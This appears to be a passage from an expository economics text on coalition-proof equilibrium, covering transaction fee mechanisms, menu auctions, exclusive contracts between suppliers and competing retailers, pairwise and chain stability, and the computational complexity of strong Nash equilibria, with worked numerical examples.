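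This is the double markup again, because the price the protocol burns is a cost to the producer, like the wholesale price in the opening example. If users' values are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the protocol burns 1/2, the producer earns the most by demanding another 1/4. To prevent this, the protocol can charge 3/4 itself, burn 1/2 and give the producer 1/4, or it can charge 1/2 and burn nothing. In both cases, the producer cannot earn more by adding its own fee.

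But these rules fail against colluders who trust each other. If the protocol charges 1/2 and burns nothing, the producer can include a user with a lower value and secretly refund part of the price, as in the earlier cashback example. *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2024), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, proves that no mechanism can resist both the monopolist's threat and collusion between trusted parties while keeping users and the producer honest. A designer therefore has to decide whether producers mostly deal with strangers or, like a large exchange that also produces blocks, with customers they know.

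For producers who deal with strangers, Ganesh and colleagues prove that posted prices with the right burn are the only suitable mechanisms that use neither randomness nor encryption. These mechanisms require unlimited block space, and the protocol has to know how users' values are distributed. With limited space, the alternatives are complicated lotteries, which the researchers consider impractical, or a second-price auction with encrypted bids. In the encrypted auction, the producer must choose its reserve price and fake bids before anyone can read the real bids, so it can't place a fake bid just below the winning ones. It can still gain by colluding with a user who reveals a bid to it.

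## Checking a market with several suppliers and competing retailers

When several suppliers sell through several competing retailers, the firms settle both prices and which retailers carry which products. In some industries nearly every retailer carries nearly every brand, while in others firms agree on exclusivity, as phone companies once did for the iPhone and pay-television companies do for many sports events and films. To predict the pattern, an analyst has to check deviations by groups that include both suppliers and retailers. It helps to start with a market where only the suppliers need to coordinate, then consider one where only the retailers do.

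### Two suppliers and one retailer

Suppose a retailer can carry product A, product B or both. Supplier A gains 8 if the retailer carries only product A and 6 if it carries both. Supplier B gains 7 if the retailer carries only product B and 5 if it carries both. Each supplier offers the retailer a payment for each possible outcome, and the retailer chooses the outcome with the highest total payment. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, call this a menu auction because each bidder submits a menu of offers.

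Suppose each supplier offers the retailer 7 to carry its product alone and nothing otherwise. The retailer gets 7 either way and carries A's product, so supplier A keeps 1 and supplier B gets nothing. The total is 8, although carrying both products would be worth 11. Neither supplier can get both products carried by changing its own offer, because the retailer would want at least 7 to carry both, and that outcome is worth only 6 to A and 5 to B. The offers are therefore a Nash equilibrium.

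Neither supplier bids seriously for "both" because the other doesn't. Bernheim and Whinston point out that a standard refinement of Nash equilibrium, which allows for small random mistakes, doesn't rule out such outcomes, and neither does uncertainty about the other bidder's preferences.

A joint deviation does remove them. If A offers 4 for "both" and B offers 3, the retailer gets 7 from that option too, and each supplier keeps 2. Neither gains by cutting its offer again, because the retailer would then go back to carrying one product for 7. The deviation is self-enforcing, so the original equilibrium is not coalition-proof.

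The suppliers can do better by also lowering their offers to be carried alone, but only up to a point. Suppose the retailer carries both products and receives $T$ in total, which leaves the suppliers $11 - T$. Supplier B could get the shelf to itself by paying slightly more than $T$, and would then keep about $7 - T$. B will therefore stay in the arrangement only if it keeps at least $7 - T$, which leaves A at most 4. By the same argument, B can keep at most 3, so the retailer gets at least 4. The suppliers reach these limits when each offers 2 for "both" and 4 to be carried alone.

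These offers are "truthful", meaning that they differ by exactly as much as the supplier's gains do. A gains 2 more from being carried alone and offers 2 more for it. Bernheim and Whinston prove that a bidder always has a truthful best reply, whatever the others offer, and that truthful equilibria maximize total value. They also prove that the bidders' payoffs in coalition-proof equilibria are exactly those in truthful ones. In a menu auction, an analyst can therefore find the coalition-proof payoffs without checking each deviation.

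With two bidders and a retailer who has no preferences of its own, the payoffs are also the same as in a Vickrey auction. Supplier A's presence reduces B's gain from 7 to 5, and A pays the difference of 2. If A's gain from being carried alone rose from 8 to 9, A would still keep 4, but B's payoff would fall to 2 and the retailer's would rise to 5, so only the retailer benefits when a supplier gains more from being carried alone.

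With three suppliers, an analyst also has to check each pair. Bernheim and Whinston give an example that one can read as a choice among three shelf plans, with the following gains.

| | Supplier A | Supplier B | Supplier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan 1** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Plan 2** | 16 | 13 | 0 |
| **Plan 3** | 0 | 0 | 13 |

In one Nash equilibrium, B pays 13 for plan 2 to beat C's offer of 13 for plan 3, and A gets its favourite plan without paying. No other equilibrium is better for all three, since A already has the most it can get. But B and C can do better together if each offers 3 for plan 1 and cuts its other offers to 6. The retailer then chooses plan 1, and B and C keep 7 each instead of nothing. In the coalition-proof equilibria, C keeps 1, and A and B share 17, with neither getting more than 10. The retailer receives 12, compared with 9 in a Vickrey auction, so the two kinds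 of auction no longer give the same result.

These results are so clean because the suppliers know each other's gains and the retailer only picks the best offer, never colluding with a supplier. The second assumption is harmless in the two-supplier example, where the retailer and A together receive 8 and could not get more by agreeing to drop B.

### Exclusive contracts that keep out an entrant

Suppose three retailers buy from one incumbent supplier. A cheaper supplier will enter the market only if at least two retailers are free to buy from it. Each retailer loses 10 if it can't buy from this entrant, and the incumbent gains 7 per retailer, or 21 in all, if the entrant stays out. The incumbent asks the retailers to sign contracts that forbid them to buy from anyone else.

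All three signing for nothing is a Nash equilibrium. If two have signed, the third can't bring in the entrant by refusing, so it gains nothing. But if two refuse together, the entrant comes in and each gains 10. Neither then wants to sign, so the equilibrium is not coalition-proof.

If the incumbent must make everyone the same offer, it has to pay each retailer 10, because two retailers would jointly refuse anything less. That costs 30, which is more than the 21 it gains from exclusion. But if it can make different offers, it needs to pay only two of them, which costs 20 and leaves a profit of 1. The third retailer gets nothing and still loses 10, because one free retailer is not enough for the entrant. The two that signed have nothing to gain by refusing, so exclusion passes the group test.

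Payments among the retailers would change this. The third retailer could pay one of the others 5 to refuse, and both would be better off. To prevent all such deals, the incumbent would have to pay any two retailers at least a combined 20, or at least 30 for all three.

The incumbent can benefit from approaching the retailers one at a time. Once the first has signed, the incumbent needs only one more, and it will pay the last retailer 10 if the second refuses. The second therefore can't prevent exclusion and has no reason to refuse. The first is in the same position, because the incumbent would still earn 1 after paying the other two 10 each. So the incumbent can get the two signatures it needs for almost nothing.

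Eric Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley set out this theory in 1991, and Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston later corrected parts of it. In *Naked Exclusion* (2000), Rasmusen and his coauthors accept the correction and restate their view that exclusion is normally too expensive, but can be profitable and wasteful under limited conditions. In laboratory experiments, Landeo and Spier (2009), also titled *Naked Exclusion*, found that letting buyers talk made exclusion less likely when the seller had to treat them alike. Among buyers who could talk, exclusion was more likely when the seller could discriminate.

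### Contracts between every supplier and every retailer

Ramezzana (2017), in *Contracting, Exclusivity and the Formation of Supply Networks with Downstream Competition*, puts competition on both sides of the market and uses coalition-proof equilibrium to predict who deals with whom. Ramezzana's *Research page* lists a later version from January 2020, titled *Contracting, Exclusivity and Incomplete Distribution Networks*. The game runs as follows:

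1. Every supplier and every retailer secretly sends a proposal to each firm on the other side. It names a wholesale price, an upfront payment and any exclusivity clause.
2. A pair has a contract if their wholesale prices and exclusivity clauses match and the retailer offers at least as much upfront as the supplier asks. The payment can be negative, in which case the supplier pays the retailer.
3. The retailers learn which pairs have contracts, but not each other's wholesale prices. They then compete for customers by choosing prices or quantities.

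Nash equilibrium predicts very little here, because a contract needs both parties' agreement. If no firm proposes a contract, none can gain by proposing one alone, so no trade is a Nash equilibrium.

### Why wholesale prices fall to cost

For example, one supplier with no costs sells through two retailers, each of which sells a quantity equal to 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. If both pay a wholesale price of 0.5, each charges customers 1 and total profit is 1, the highest possible. The supplier receives half of that profit through the wholesale price and can collect most of the rest through the upfront payments.

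But the supplier and retailer 1 can secretly agree on a lower wholesale price. Retailer 2 doesn't see this and keeps charging 1. The pair's best choice is a wholesale price of 0.25, which leads retailer 1 to charge 0.875. Before counting retailer 2's upfront payment, this raises the pair's joint profit from 0.75 to 0.766 and lowers retailer 2's profit from 0.25 to 0.219.

In this example, a pair's best secret price is always half of what the other retailer pays. Only a wholesale price of zero for both retailers, which is the supplier's cost, leaves no pair with a reason to cut. More generally, write $c$ for the supplier's cost per unit, $w_{sj}$ for the wholesale price that retailer $j$ pays supplier $s$, and $q_{sj}$ for the quantity it sells. No pair can gain by changing its own wholesale price only if

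$$\sum_{j} (w_{sj} - c)\,\frac{dq_{sj}}{dw_{sr}} = 0 \quad \text{for every retailer } r \text{ that supplier } s \text{ serves.}$$

A retailer's wholesale price for a product affects its own sales of that product more than the other retailers' combined sales of it, so the only solution is for every wholesale price to equal $c$.

The supplier and both retailers could agree to go back to 0.5, but one of the pairs would then undercut the agreement again. The coalition-proof test therefore does not count this joint deviation. Ramezzana sees this as an advantage, because earlier researchers had found that when retailers are close rivals on price, a supplier may gain by raising several wholesale prices at once. If a model counts such moves even when they would not last, it may have no equilibrium.

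The prediction doesn't fit many real markets. In *Discussion of Contracting, Exclusivity, and the Formation of Supply Networks*, presented at a Federal Trade Commission conference, Yurukoglu (2017) accepts the theory but observes that cable television, music streaming, truck fuel and some medical procedures all have simple unit prices above cost. He suspects that the models leave something out.

One candidate is secrecy. Ramezzana assumes that firms can't commit publicly to their prices, but lists industries in which they can. For example, some American states require alcohol wholesalers to post their prices and keep to them for 30 days, and New Hampshire publishes what insurers pay healthcare providers. Another candidate is time. Do and Miklós-Thal (2020) study a supplier that repeatedly renegotiates with its retailers at different times. The temptation to undercut weakens when the firms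 are patient and the other supplier-retailer pairs can react quickly.

### When a joint deviation pays

Once wholesale prices equal cost, only the upfront payments divide the profits, and the analyst can compare networks, meaning patterns of who supplies whom. Write $\Pi_r^g$ for retailer $r$'s profit in network $g$ before upfront payments, $t_{sr}$ for its payment to supplier $s$, and $\ell_{sr}^g$ for 1 if the two have a contract and 0 if not. A coalition $Z$ can move from network $g$ to network $h$ and make every member better off exactly when

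$$\sum_{r \in Z} (\Pi_r^h - \Pi_r^g) \;>\; \sum_{s \in Z}\sum_{r \notin Z} (\ell_{sr}^g - \ell_{sr}^h)\,t_{sr} \;-\; \sum_{r \in Z}\sum_{s \notin Z} (\ell_{sr}^g - \ell_{sr}^h)\,t_{sr}.$$

The left side is the extra profit the coalition's retailers earn. The right side is the payments the coalition's suppliers lose from outside retailers, minus the payments its retailers save by dropping outside suppliers. Payments between members don't appear, because the members can divide their total however they like.

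Suppose there are two suppliers, A and B, and two retailers that compete by choosing quantities. Customers don't care which retailer they buy from, and they see the two products as partial substitutes. An extra unit of one product lowers the other's price by half as much as its own. Ramezzana's linear demand model gives these profits before upfront payments, scaled to whole numbers.

| Network | Retailer 1 | Retailer 2 | Total |
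|---|---|---|---|
| Both shops sell both products | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Retailer 1 sells both, retailer 2 sells one | 525 | 300 | 825 |
| Each shop sells a different product | 432 | 432 | 864 |
| Retailer 1 sells both, retailer 2 sells nothing | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Both shops sell the same product | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Retailer 1 sells one, retailer 2 sells nothing | 675 | 0 | 675 |

Fewer contracts lower profits by giving customers less choice, but raise them by reducing competition. The firms' combined profit is highest when a single shop sells both products.

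### Without exclusive contracts

If the firms can't sign exclusive contracts, that network doesn't last. Retailer 2 can offer supplier A a small payment for the right to sell A's product. Supplier A still keeps its payment from retailer 1, retailer 2 earns 300, and retailer 1's profit drops from 900 to 525.

The network in which each retailer sells a different product fails too. Suppose retailer 1 sells A and retailer 2 sells B. If supplier A and retailer 2 add a contract, retailer 2's profit rises from 432 to 525. No payments to or from outsiders change, so the right side of the condition is zero and the pair has 93 to share. Supplier B and retailer 1 can then add the last missing contract, which raises retailer 1's profit from 300 to 400. Each new contract benefits the pair that signs it, but total profit falls from 864 to 825 and then to 800.

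The network with all four contracts survives if each payment is above 0 and no more than 100. A retailer that dropped one product would lose 400 − 300 = 100 of profit, so it won't pay more than that. All four firms would gain by moving to the network worth 864, so the network with all four contracts isn't a strong Nash equilibrium. It is still coalition-proof, because one pair would add a contract again after the move, which means the deviation isn't self-enforcing.

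The answer can change when retailers compete on price. In the same example, each retailer earns 400 when the two sell different products. If retailer 2 also took on product A, both retailers would sell it at cost, and retailer 2's profit would fall to 225. The network with different products therefore survives even without exclusive contracts. Ramezzana finds that this happens only when retailers compete on price and are close substitutes. In every other case, both retailers sell both products.

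That conclusion assumes that rival retailers can discuss which products each will refuse to stock. Such market-sharing agreements are illegal in most countries. If the law actually prevents these talks, the network in which both shops sell both products is also an equilibrium, because nobody can organise a joint move away from it. Limiting which groups can coordinate often adds equilibria, and here the added one is better for shoppers.

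### With exclusive contracts

Exclusive contracts make the members of a coalition keep promises they would otherwise break. Suppose both retailers sell both products and each retailer pays each supplier 50. Supplier A and retailer 1 then agree to deal only with each other. Retailer 1's profit before payments rises by 32. Supplier A loses the 50 from retailer 2, but retailer 1 saves 50 by dropping supplier B, so the pair gains 32. An exclusive contract prevents supplier A from going back to retailer 2 for another 50, as it otherwise would.

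In the example, the only equilibrium without randomising now has both suppliers dealing exclusively with one shop, which pays each of them 450 and keeps nothing. If it paid less, the other shop could outbid it for both suppliers. The other shop can't win over just one supplier, because selling a single product against a rival with the other product would earn it only 432.

Compared with the market without exclusive contracts, the retail markup rises by half and customers buy a quarter less of each product. Each supplier's income rises from at most 200 to 450, while each retailer's falls from at least 200 to zero. Ramezzana proves for the two-by-two model that exclusive contracts hurt consumers and reduce total welfare whenever they change the network. Even when nobody signs one, the possibility of exclusive contracts can shift profits to the suppliers, because it makes the threat to shut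 out a retailer credible.

Every equilibrium with exclusive contracts that Ramezzana finds is also a strong Nash equilibrium and maximizes the firms' total profit. An analyst who checks only the firms would call such a market stable and efficient. Nocke and Rey (2017), in *Exclusive Dealing and Vertical Integration in Interlocking Relationships*, also conclude that manufacturers and retailers have an incentive to shut out rivals with exclusive contracts, at consumers' expense. In their model each firm can approach only one partner about such a deal, whereas Ramezzana lets a retailer sign up both suppliers at once.

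Retailers may have gaps on their shelves for reasons other than exclusion. Mauleon, Sempere and Vannetelbosch, in *Networks of manufacturers and retailers*, study links that are costly to maintain and find that the best network for society isn't always stable. Yurukoglu wants to know whether limited shelf space or unusual cost patterns could explain the gaps without any change to the contracting model.

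### When firms can pay only after they have formed links

In some industries firms must invest in a relationship before they negotiate payments. Ramezzana models this by having firms first form links without payments, then bargain over fees in pairs. With equal bargaining power, a supplier's fee is half of what the retailer would lose without that supplier.

In the network where each shop sells a different product, each supplier receives half of its retailer's profit of 432, or 216. If supplier A also starts supplying retailer 2, retailer 1's profit falls to 300, so A's fee from it falls to 150. Adding A's product raises retailer 2's profit before fees by 525 − 432 = 93, and retailer 2 pays A half of that, 46.5. Supplier A's income would therefore fall from 216 to 196.5, so it refuses. Retailer 2 would gain 150 overall and could easily compensate A, but it can't pay in advance.

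So the same market ends up with three different networks, depending on what the firms can promise and pay.

| What the firms can do | Network that survives | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Pay upfront, without exclusive contracts | Both shops sell both products | 800 |
| Pay only after forming links | Each shop sells a different product | 864 |
| Pay upfront and sign exclusive contracts | One shop sells both products | 900 |

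### Following the payments from one deviation to the next

Ramezzana turns the definition of coalition-proofness into a procedure for testing a network:

1. List every network that some coalition could move to without help from outsiders, and apply the profit condition to each. If some set of payments makes every such move unprofitable, the network is a strong Nash equilibrium and therefore coalition-proof.
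2. Otherwise, for each set of payments and each profitable move, work out the full range of new payments that would make every member of the coalition better off.
3. For each of these new payments, look for further profitable moves by smaller groups inside the coalition. If there are new payments at which no such move exists, the original deviation is self-enforcing, and the network fails at the payments it started from.
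4. If every new payment leaves room for a further move, check in the same way whether that move is itself self-enforcing, and so on down to single firms.

Steps 2 and 3 take the most work, because the payments in each deviation depend on the payments in the one before. Suppose exclusive contracts are available, both shops sell both products, and each payment is 50, so each supplier earns 100 and each retailer 300. Retailer 1 and both suppliers consider shutting out retailer 2. The new payment to each supplier must be above 100 for the suppliers to agree, and below 300 for retailer 1 to keep more than 300 of the 900. The analyst then has to check whether supplier A and retailer 1 would go on to drop supplier B. At a payment of $T$ they hold $900 - T$ between them, and on their own they would earn 432, so they would drop B only if $T$ were above 468. Every payment between 100 and 300 is below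 that, so the plan is self-enforcing. Different original payments would have changed both the range and the comparison.

The figure of 432 depends on what happens to supplier B and retailer 2, the firms that the pair leaves behind. Supplier B had promised retailer 1 exclusivity, so it has made no offer to retailer 2. If both stayed without a partner, supplier A and retailer 1 would have the market to themselves and earn 675. Ramezzana considers this unrealistic and assumes that supplier B and retailer 2 would partner with each other. This assumption is a small exception to the coalition-proofness rule that outsiders never respond, which Kalai and Xue criticised.

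Sometimes no payments work. Suppose customers slightly prefer one shop or the other, so that a unit sold in one shop lowers the price in the other by only 0.8 times as much as it would without this preference. Each retailer now earns about 469 if the two sell different products and 344 if they sell the same one, while a single shop with both products still earns 900. Consider the network in which the retailers sell different products and each pays its supplier $T$.

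- Retailer 1 and the two suppliers hold $469 + T$ between them and could earn 900 by shutting out retailer 2. To prevent this, $T$ must be at least 431.
- The two retailers and supplier A hold $938 - T$ and could earn 689 by shutting out supplier B. To prevent this, $T$ can be at most 249.

No payment satisfies both conditions, and the other networks fail too, so the market has no equilibrium unless firms randomise. Schutz (2024), in *Competition with Exclusive Contracts in Vertically Related Markets*, also reaches a non-existence result for two suppliers that offer exclusive contracts to two competing retailers. Non-existence means that every arrangement has a group willing to break it, but it doesn't predict what the firms will do.

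Two suppliers and two retailers can form 16 networks and 15 coalitions. With three of each, there are 512 networks and 63 coalitions, and each deviation can lead to further deviations. Ramezzana therefore solves only the two-by-two case in detail.

### Checking only pairs

Most applied work avoids these nested checks by testing one pair of firms at a time. In a contract equilibrium, each supplier and retailer with a contract choose the terms that maximise their joint profit, given all other contracts. In "Nash-in-Nash" bargaining, which goes back to a 1988 paper by Henrick Horn and Asher Wolinsky, each pair splits the gains from its contract by a standard bargaining formula, again taking all other contracts as given. Economists have used this method to study how television channels divide profits with distributors, and how hospitals divide them with insurers.

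A network can pass both methods' tests even if every firm would like to leave it. Suppose the two retailers are in different towns and share no customers. Each retailer earns 900 if it sells both products and 675 if it sells one. Supplier A and retailer 1 have promised each other exclusivity, and so have supplier B and retailer 2. For supplier A to sell to retailer 2, retailer 1 has to release supplier A and supplier B has to release retailer 2. No pair can arrange this alone, so the network passes the pairwise tests, although the four firms together could earn 1,800 instead of 1,350.

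A pairwise test also takes each member's other contracts as given, so it can't detect a plan that requires changing two contracts together. Ramezzana mentions a retailer that would gain by signing up two suppliers exclusively, but not by signing up only one of them while its contract with the other stayed as it was.

Yurukoglu disputes the claim that the pairwise approach can't predict networks at all. If two identical manufacturers could supply a single retailer and only one does, the retailer and the excluded manufacturer could make a profitable deal, so the pairwise test rejects that network. He also asks why the coalition-proof test should let only members of the deviating group deviate again, and whether firms could reach the outcomes it predicts through ordinary offers and counteroffers.

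Nash-in-Nash bargaining gives a precise division of profits, which a researcher can compare with data, whereas the coalition-proof test gives only a range, such as payments between 0 and 100. But to predict whether a merger or a ban on exclusive contracts will change who deals with whom, an analyst has to consider the joint moves that pairwise tests leave out.

### Checking chains of contracts

Chain stability is a test for trading networks that checks more groups than pairs but not every coalition. Michael Ostrovsky proposed it in 2008 for supply chains, in which firms buy from some firms and sell to others. Suppose a manufacturer can make an item for 2, a wholesaler can handle it for 3, and a shop can sell it for 9. No pair can profit alone, because the wholesaler won't buy an item it can't sell and can't sell an item it doesn't have. But if the manufacturer sells to the wholesaler and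 the wholesaler sells to the shop, the two contracts together create a gain of 9 − 2 − 3 = 4. These contracts form a chain, in which the buyer in one contract is the seller in the next. Roughly, a network is chain-stable if no firm wants to drop any of its contracts and no chain of firms would gain by adding new ones.

Checking only chains of contracts can miss gains from trade. Suppose a shop can sell a printer and its ink together for 9 but can't sell either alone. One supplier can make the printer for 2, and another can make the ink for 2. The shop is the buyer in both contracts, so they don't form a chain. Neither contract is worth signing alone, so the test misses the gain of 5 from signing both.

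John Hatfield, Scott Kominers, Ostrovsky and two colleagues later proved that checking chains is enough to rule out profitable deviations by any group if firms' preferences are "fully substitutable" and meet a further regularity condition. Roughly, full substitutability means that having one supplier never makes another more valuable to a firm, having one customer never makes another more valuable, and gaining a customer never makes a supplier less valuable. The printer and ink example violates full substitutability.

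These results can't shorten the check when retailers compete, because they assume that a firm's profit depends only on its own contracts. Ramezzana notes that this literature, including Ostrovsky's paper, leaves out competition between buyers in the final market. In the example with two shops, retailer 1's profit falls from 432 to 300 when retailer 2 signs a contract with supplier A, even though retailer 1's own contracts stay the same.

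## Computing the check, and measuring how far a market falls short

Checking the market with two suppliers and two retailers took several steps, although it has only 16 networks and 15 coalitions. If ten participants each have five possible actions, testing a profile for Nash equilibrium takes 10 × 5 = 50 checks of what a participant would get from an action. Ten of these are trivial because they concern the action the participant already takes. In a test against groups, each participant has six options: staying out of the coalition, or joining it and taking one of the five actions. This gives 6¹⁰ − 1 = 60,466,175 joint moves, leaving out the case in which nobody joins.

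| Largest group checked | Joint moves to check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 1,175 |
| 3 | 16,175 |
| 5 | 934,925 |
| 10 | 60,466,175 |

A computer can do 60 million simple checks in seconds. Twenty participants require about 3.7 quadrillion checks, which would take about six weeks at a billion per second.

Coalition-proofness also requires checking whether a smaller group within a deviating coalition would gain by deviating again. With ten participants, there are about 678 trillion ways to combine a first joint move with a second one by such a group, and the recursion can go further. The analyst can skip first moves that leave some member no better off, which reduces the work.

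### Randomised strategies

These counts cover only fixed actions. Checking fixed actions is enough for a single participant, because a randomised action's expected payoff is an average of the fixed actions' payoffs and so can't exceed the best of them. It isn't enough for groups, as *On the Verification and Computation of Strong Nash Equilibrium* (Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm, 2017) shows with a game of the following form.

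| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The profile (C, Z) is a Nash equilibrium, and no other cell gives both players more than 1. But if player 1 randomises evenly between A and B, and player 2 between X and Y, each has an expected payoff of 2.5, so (C, Z) is not a strong Nash equilibrium. The randomised profile is a strong Nash equilibrium, because neither player gains by deviating alone and their payoffs never total more than 5.

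To test a profile against randomised deviations, Gatti and colleagues search every coalition for a plan that raises every member's payoff. They prove that each member needs to randomise over at most as many actions as the coalition has members. For two players with 50 actions each, this leaves about 1.5 million ways to choose two actions for each player. For a fixed number of players, the work grows only as a power of the number of actions, so computer scientists call the method efficient. With $n$ players, however, the bound on that power is $n^2 + n$, which is 12 for three players and 110 for ten.

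### Finding a strong Nash equilibrium

Finding a profile that passes is harder than checking a given one. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, turn any logical formula into a two-player game. One example is the formula "(x or not y) and (not x or y)", which is true when x and y have the same value. In its game, each player can name a variable, a value for a variable (such as "x is true"), one of the two clauses in brackets, or an exit option.

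The players' total payoff is highest when they name values that don't contradict each other. A player gains by naming a variable that the opponent neglects, or a clause that the opponent's values make false. So in every Nash equilibrium without the exit option, the players randomise evenly over a full set of values that makes the formula true. The only other equilibrium is for both to choose the exit. If the exit gives a very low payoff, that equilibrium isn't strong, because both players would prefer to name the same value.

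The game therefore has a strong Nash equilibrium exactly when some set of values makes the formula true. Deciding whether such values exist is the classic NP-complete problem. Anyone can quickly check a proposed set of values, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one whenever one exists.

The problem is at least as hard with three or more players. Berthelsen and Hansen (2020), in *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria*, prove that it is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a compendium of problems of this difficulty, includes their result.

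Gatti and colleagues had concluded that the problem was only NP-complete, since one could guess a profile and then check it. Berthelsen and Hansen point out that the guess may be impossible to write down. The probabilities that keep a player indifferent solve linear equations when there are two players, but with three the equations multiply two players' probabilities together, so the solutions can be irrational. Even rational solutions may need a number of digits that grows exponentially with the size of the game.

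Other refinements of Nash equilibrium don't add this much difficulty. A perfect equilibrium, for example, has to survive small random mistakes by individual players. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) summarises decades of work as showing that such equilibria are mostly no harder to find than ordinary Nash equilibria. But checking whether a given profile is perfect can still be NP-hard, even with three players who all want the same outcome.

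Gatti and colleagues designed a search for two-player games that finds a Nash equilibrium and checks whether it is strong. If it isn't, the check produces a strategy profile that both players prefer. The search then rules out every equilibrium that gives both players lower payoffs than this profile, and looks for another equilibrium.

Searching for a strong equilibrium took about 100 times as long as finding one Nash equilibrium. In one class of random games with 50 actions per player, the search averaged 54 seconds when a strong equilibrium existed and almost 11 hours when none did. None of the price-competition games had a strong equilibrium.

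Every one of these test games that had a strong equilibrium had one in which nobody randomised. Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm (2013), in *On the complexity of strong Nash equilibrium*, explain why this is typical. In a two-player game, a strong equilibrium can involve randomising only if the payoffs from the actions in use all lie on a straight line, as (5, 0) and (0, 5) do in the table above. After almost any small change to the payoffs, they no longer do.

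For example, suppose player 1 gets 5.1 instead of 5 at (A, X). In the randomised equilibrium, player 2 now chooses X with probability 0.495. Both players can gain about 0.01 if player 1 always chooses A and player 2 raises that probability to 0.4975. The changed game has no strong Nash equilibrium, although the old equilibrium falls short by only about 0.01 per player.

In games with random payoffs, players don't randomise in any strong equilibrium, so a computer can list these equilibria quickly. Analysts of real markets can't rely on this completely, because the payoffs of participants who divide a fixed sum always lie on a straight line.

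### When there is nothing to find

More computing power doesn't help if no profile passes the check. Moreno and Wooders show that this happens in Einy and Peleg's three-player game, where for every correlated equilibrium, some pair of players has a self-enforcing deviation. Player 1 chooses U or D, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses A or B.

| | L and A | R and A | L and B | R and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
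| **U** | 3, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 0 | 0, 3, 2 |
| **D** | 2, 0, 3 | 2, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 2 |

Any two players can secure payoffs of 3 and 2, whatever the third does. Players 1 and 2 do it with U and L, players 2 and 3 with R and B, and players 3 and 1 with A and D.

Under any agreement that no single player wants to break, the payoffs never total more than 5, so the worst-off player expects at most 5/3. If this is player 1, he can propose to player 3 that they play D and A, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 3 a payoff of 3. Both gain, because player 3 can't already have been getting 3 for certain, or player 1 would have been getting 2.

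Player 3 has no reason to break the new deal, since it pays him 3, the highest payoff in the game. Player 1 could break it by playing U, which pays him 3 if player 2 plays L and nothing otherwise, whatever player 3 does. He had no reason to break the original agreement, so always playing U must have paid him at most 5/3 under it. Player 2 behaves as before, so U still pays player 1 at most 5/3, which is less than the 2 he gets from the new deal.

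The deal is therefore self-enforcing, and the original agreement isn't coalition-proof. The game is symmetric, so the same argument works if player 2 or player 3 is the worst off.

Every agreement in this game fails the check, so an analyst who wants to choose between them can measure how badly each one fails.

### Measuring the shortfall

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, measure an agreement by the largest average gain per member that any coalition can get by deviating. They call this its coalition exploitability. Write $\pi$ for the agreement, which gives a probability to each profile $s$, and $t_S$ for the actions to which coalition $S$ switches. The coalition exploitability is

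$$\max_{S}\ \max_{t_S}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\big[u_i(t_S, s_{-S}) - u_i(s)\big].$$

A minimum average-strong equilibrium is an agreement that minimizes this number. Every finite game has one. The formula counts only a coalition's total gain, so it assumes that members can pay each other. It also assumes that a coalition chooses its new actions before seeing any signal.

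In the three-player game, always playing (U, L, A) gives the players payoffs of 3, 2 and 0. Players 2 and 3 could raise their total from 2 to 5, so the coalition exploitability, their average gain, is 1.5. If the players rotate evenly among the outcomes with payoffs (3, 2, 0), (0, 3, 2) and (2, 0, 3), each has an expected payoff of 5/3. Any pair could then raise its total from 10/3 to 5, an average gain of 0.83.

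No agreement has a coalition exploitability below 0.83. Each player belongs to two pairs, so the three pairs' totals add up to at most 2 × 5 = 10. Each pair could secure 5 on its own, or 15 across the three, so at least one pair can gain 5/3, about 0.83 per member. Both agreements fail the coalition-proof test, but groups have much less to gain by breaking the rotation.

Liu and colleagues also apply the measure to a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs.

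| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

As before, the pair can break mutual defection, and either player alone can break mutual cooperation, here with a gain of 0.4 per member in both cases. If a shared coin decides which player cooperates and which defects, each expects 0.5. A player who ignores the coin and always defects expects 0.6, because the other still cooperates half the time. The pair can also get 0.6 each by always cooperating.

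| Agreement | Payoff to each | Largest gain alone | Average gain for the pair | Coalition exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both cooperate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Each tosses a separate coin | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| One shared coin picks who defects | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The shared coin is the best possible agreement by this measure, but it isn't a Nash equilibrium or even a correlated one. The word "equilibrium" in its name is therefore a little misleading. Each player would gain 0.1 on average by ignoring the coin, and a player who waits until the coin comes up for cooperation can gain 0.2 by deviating then. The agreement makes sense only if something outside the game, such as a small penalty, outweighs gains of this size.

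Tolerating small gains from deviating alone can allow players to reach a much higher total payoff. Liu and colleagues plot the highest total payoff against the largest such gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total rises from 0.4 to 1.0 as the tolerated gain rises from 0 to 0.1. Raising the tolerated gain further to 0.4 adds only 0.2 to the total.

### Computing the measure

For small games, a linear program finds the best agreement. It has one variable for each profile and one constraint for each joint move. For the game with ten participants and five actions each, the program has 9,765,625 variables and 60,466,175 constraints.

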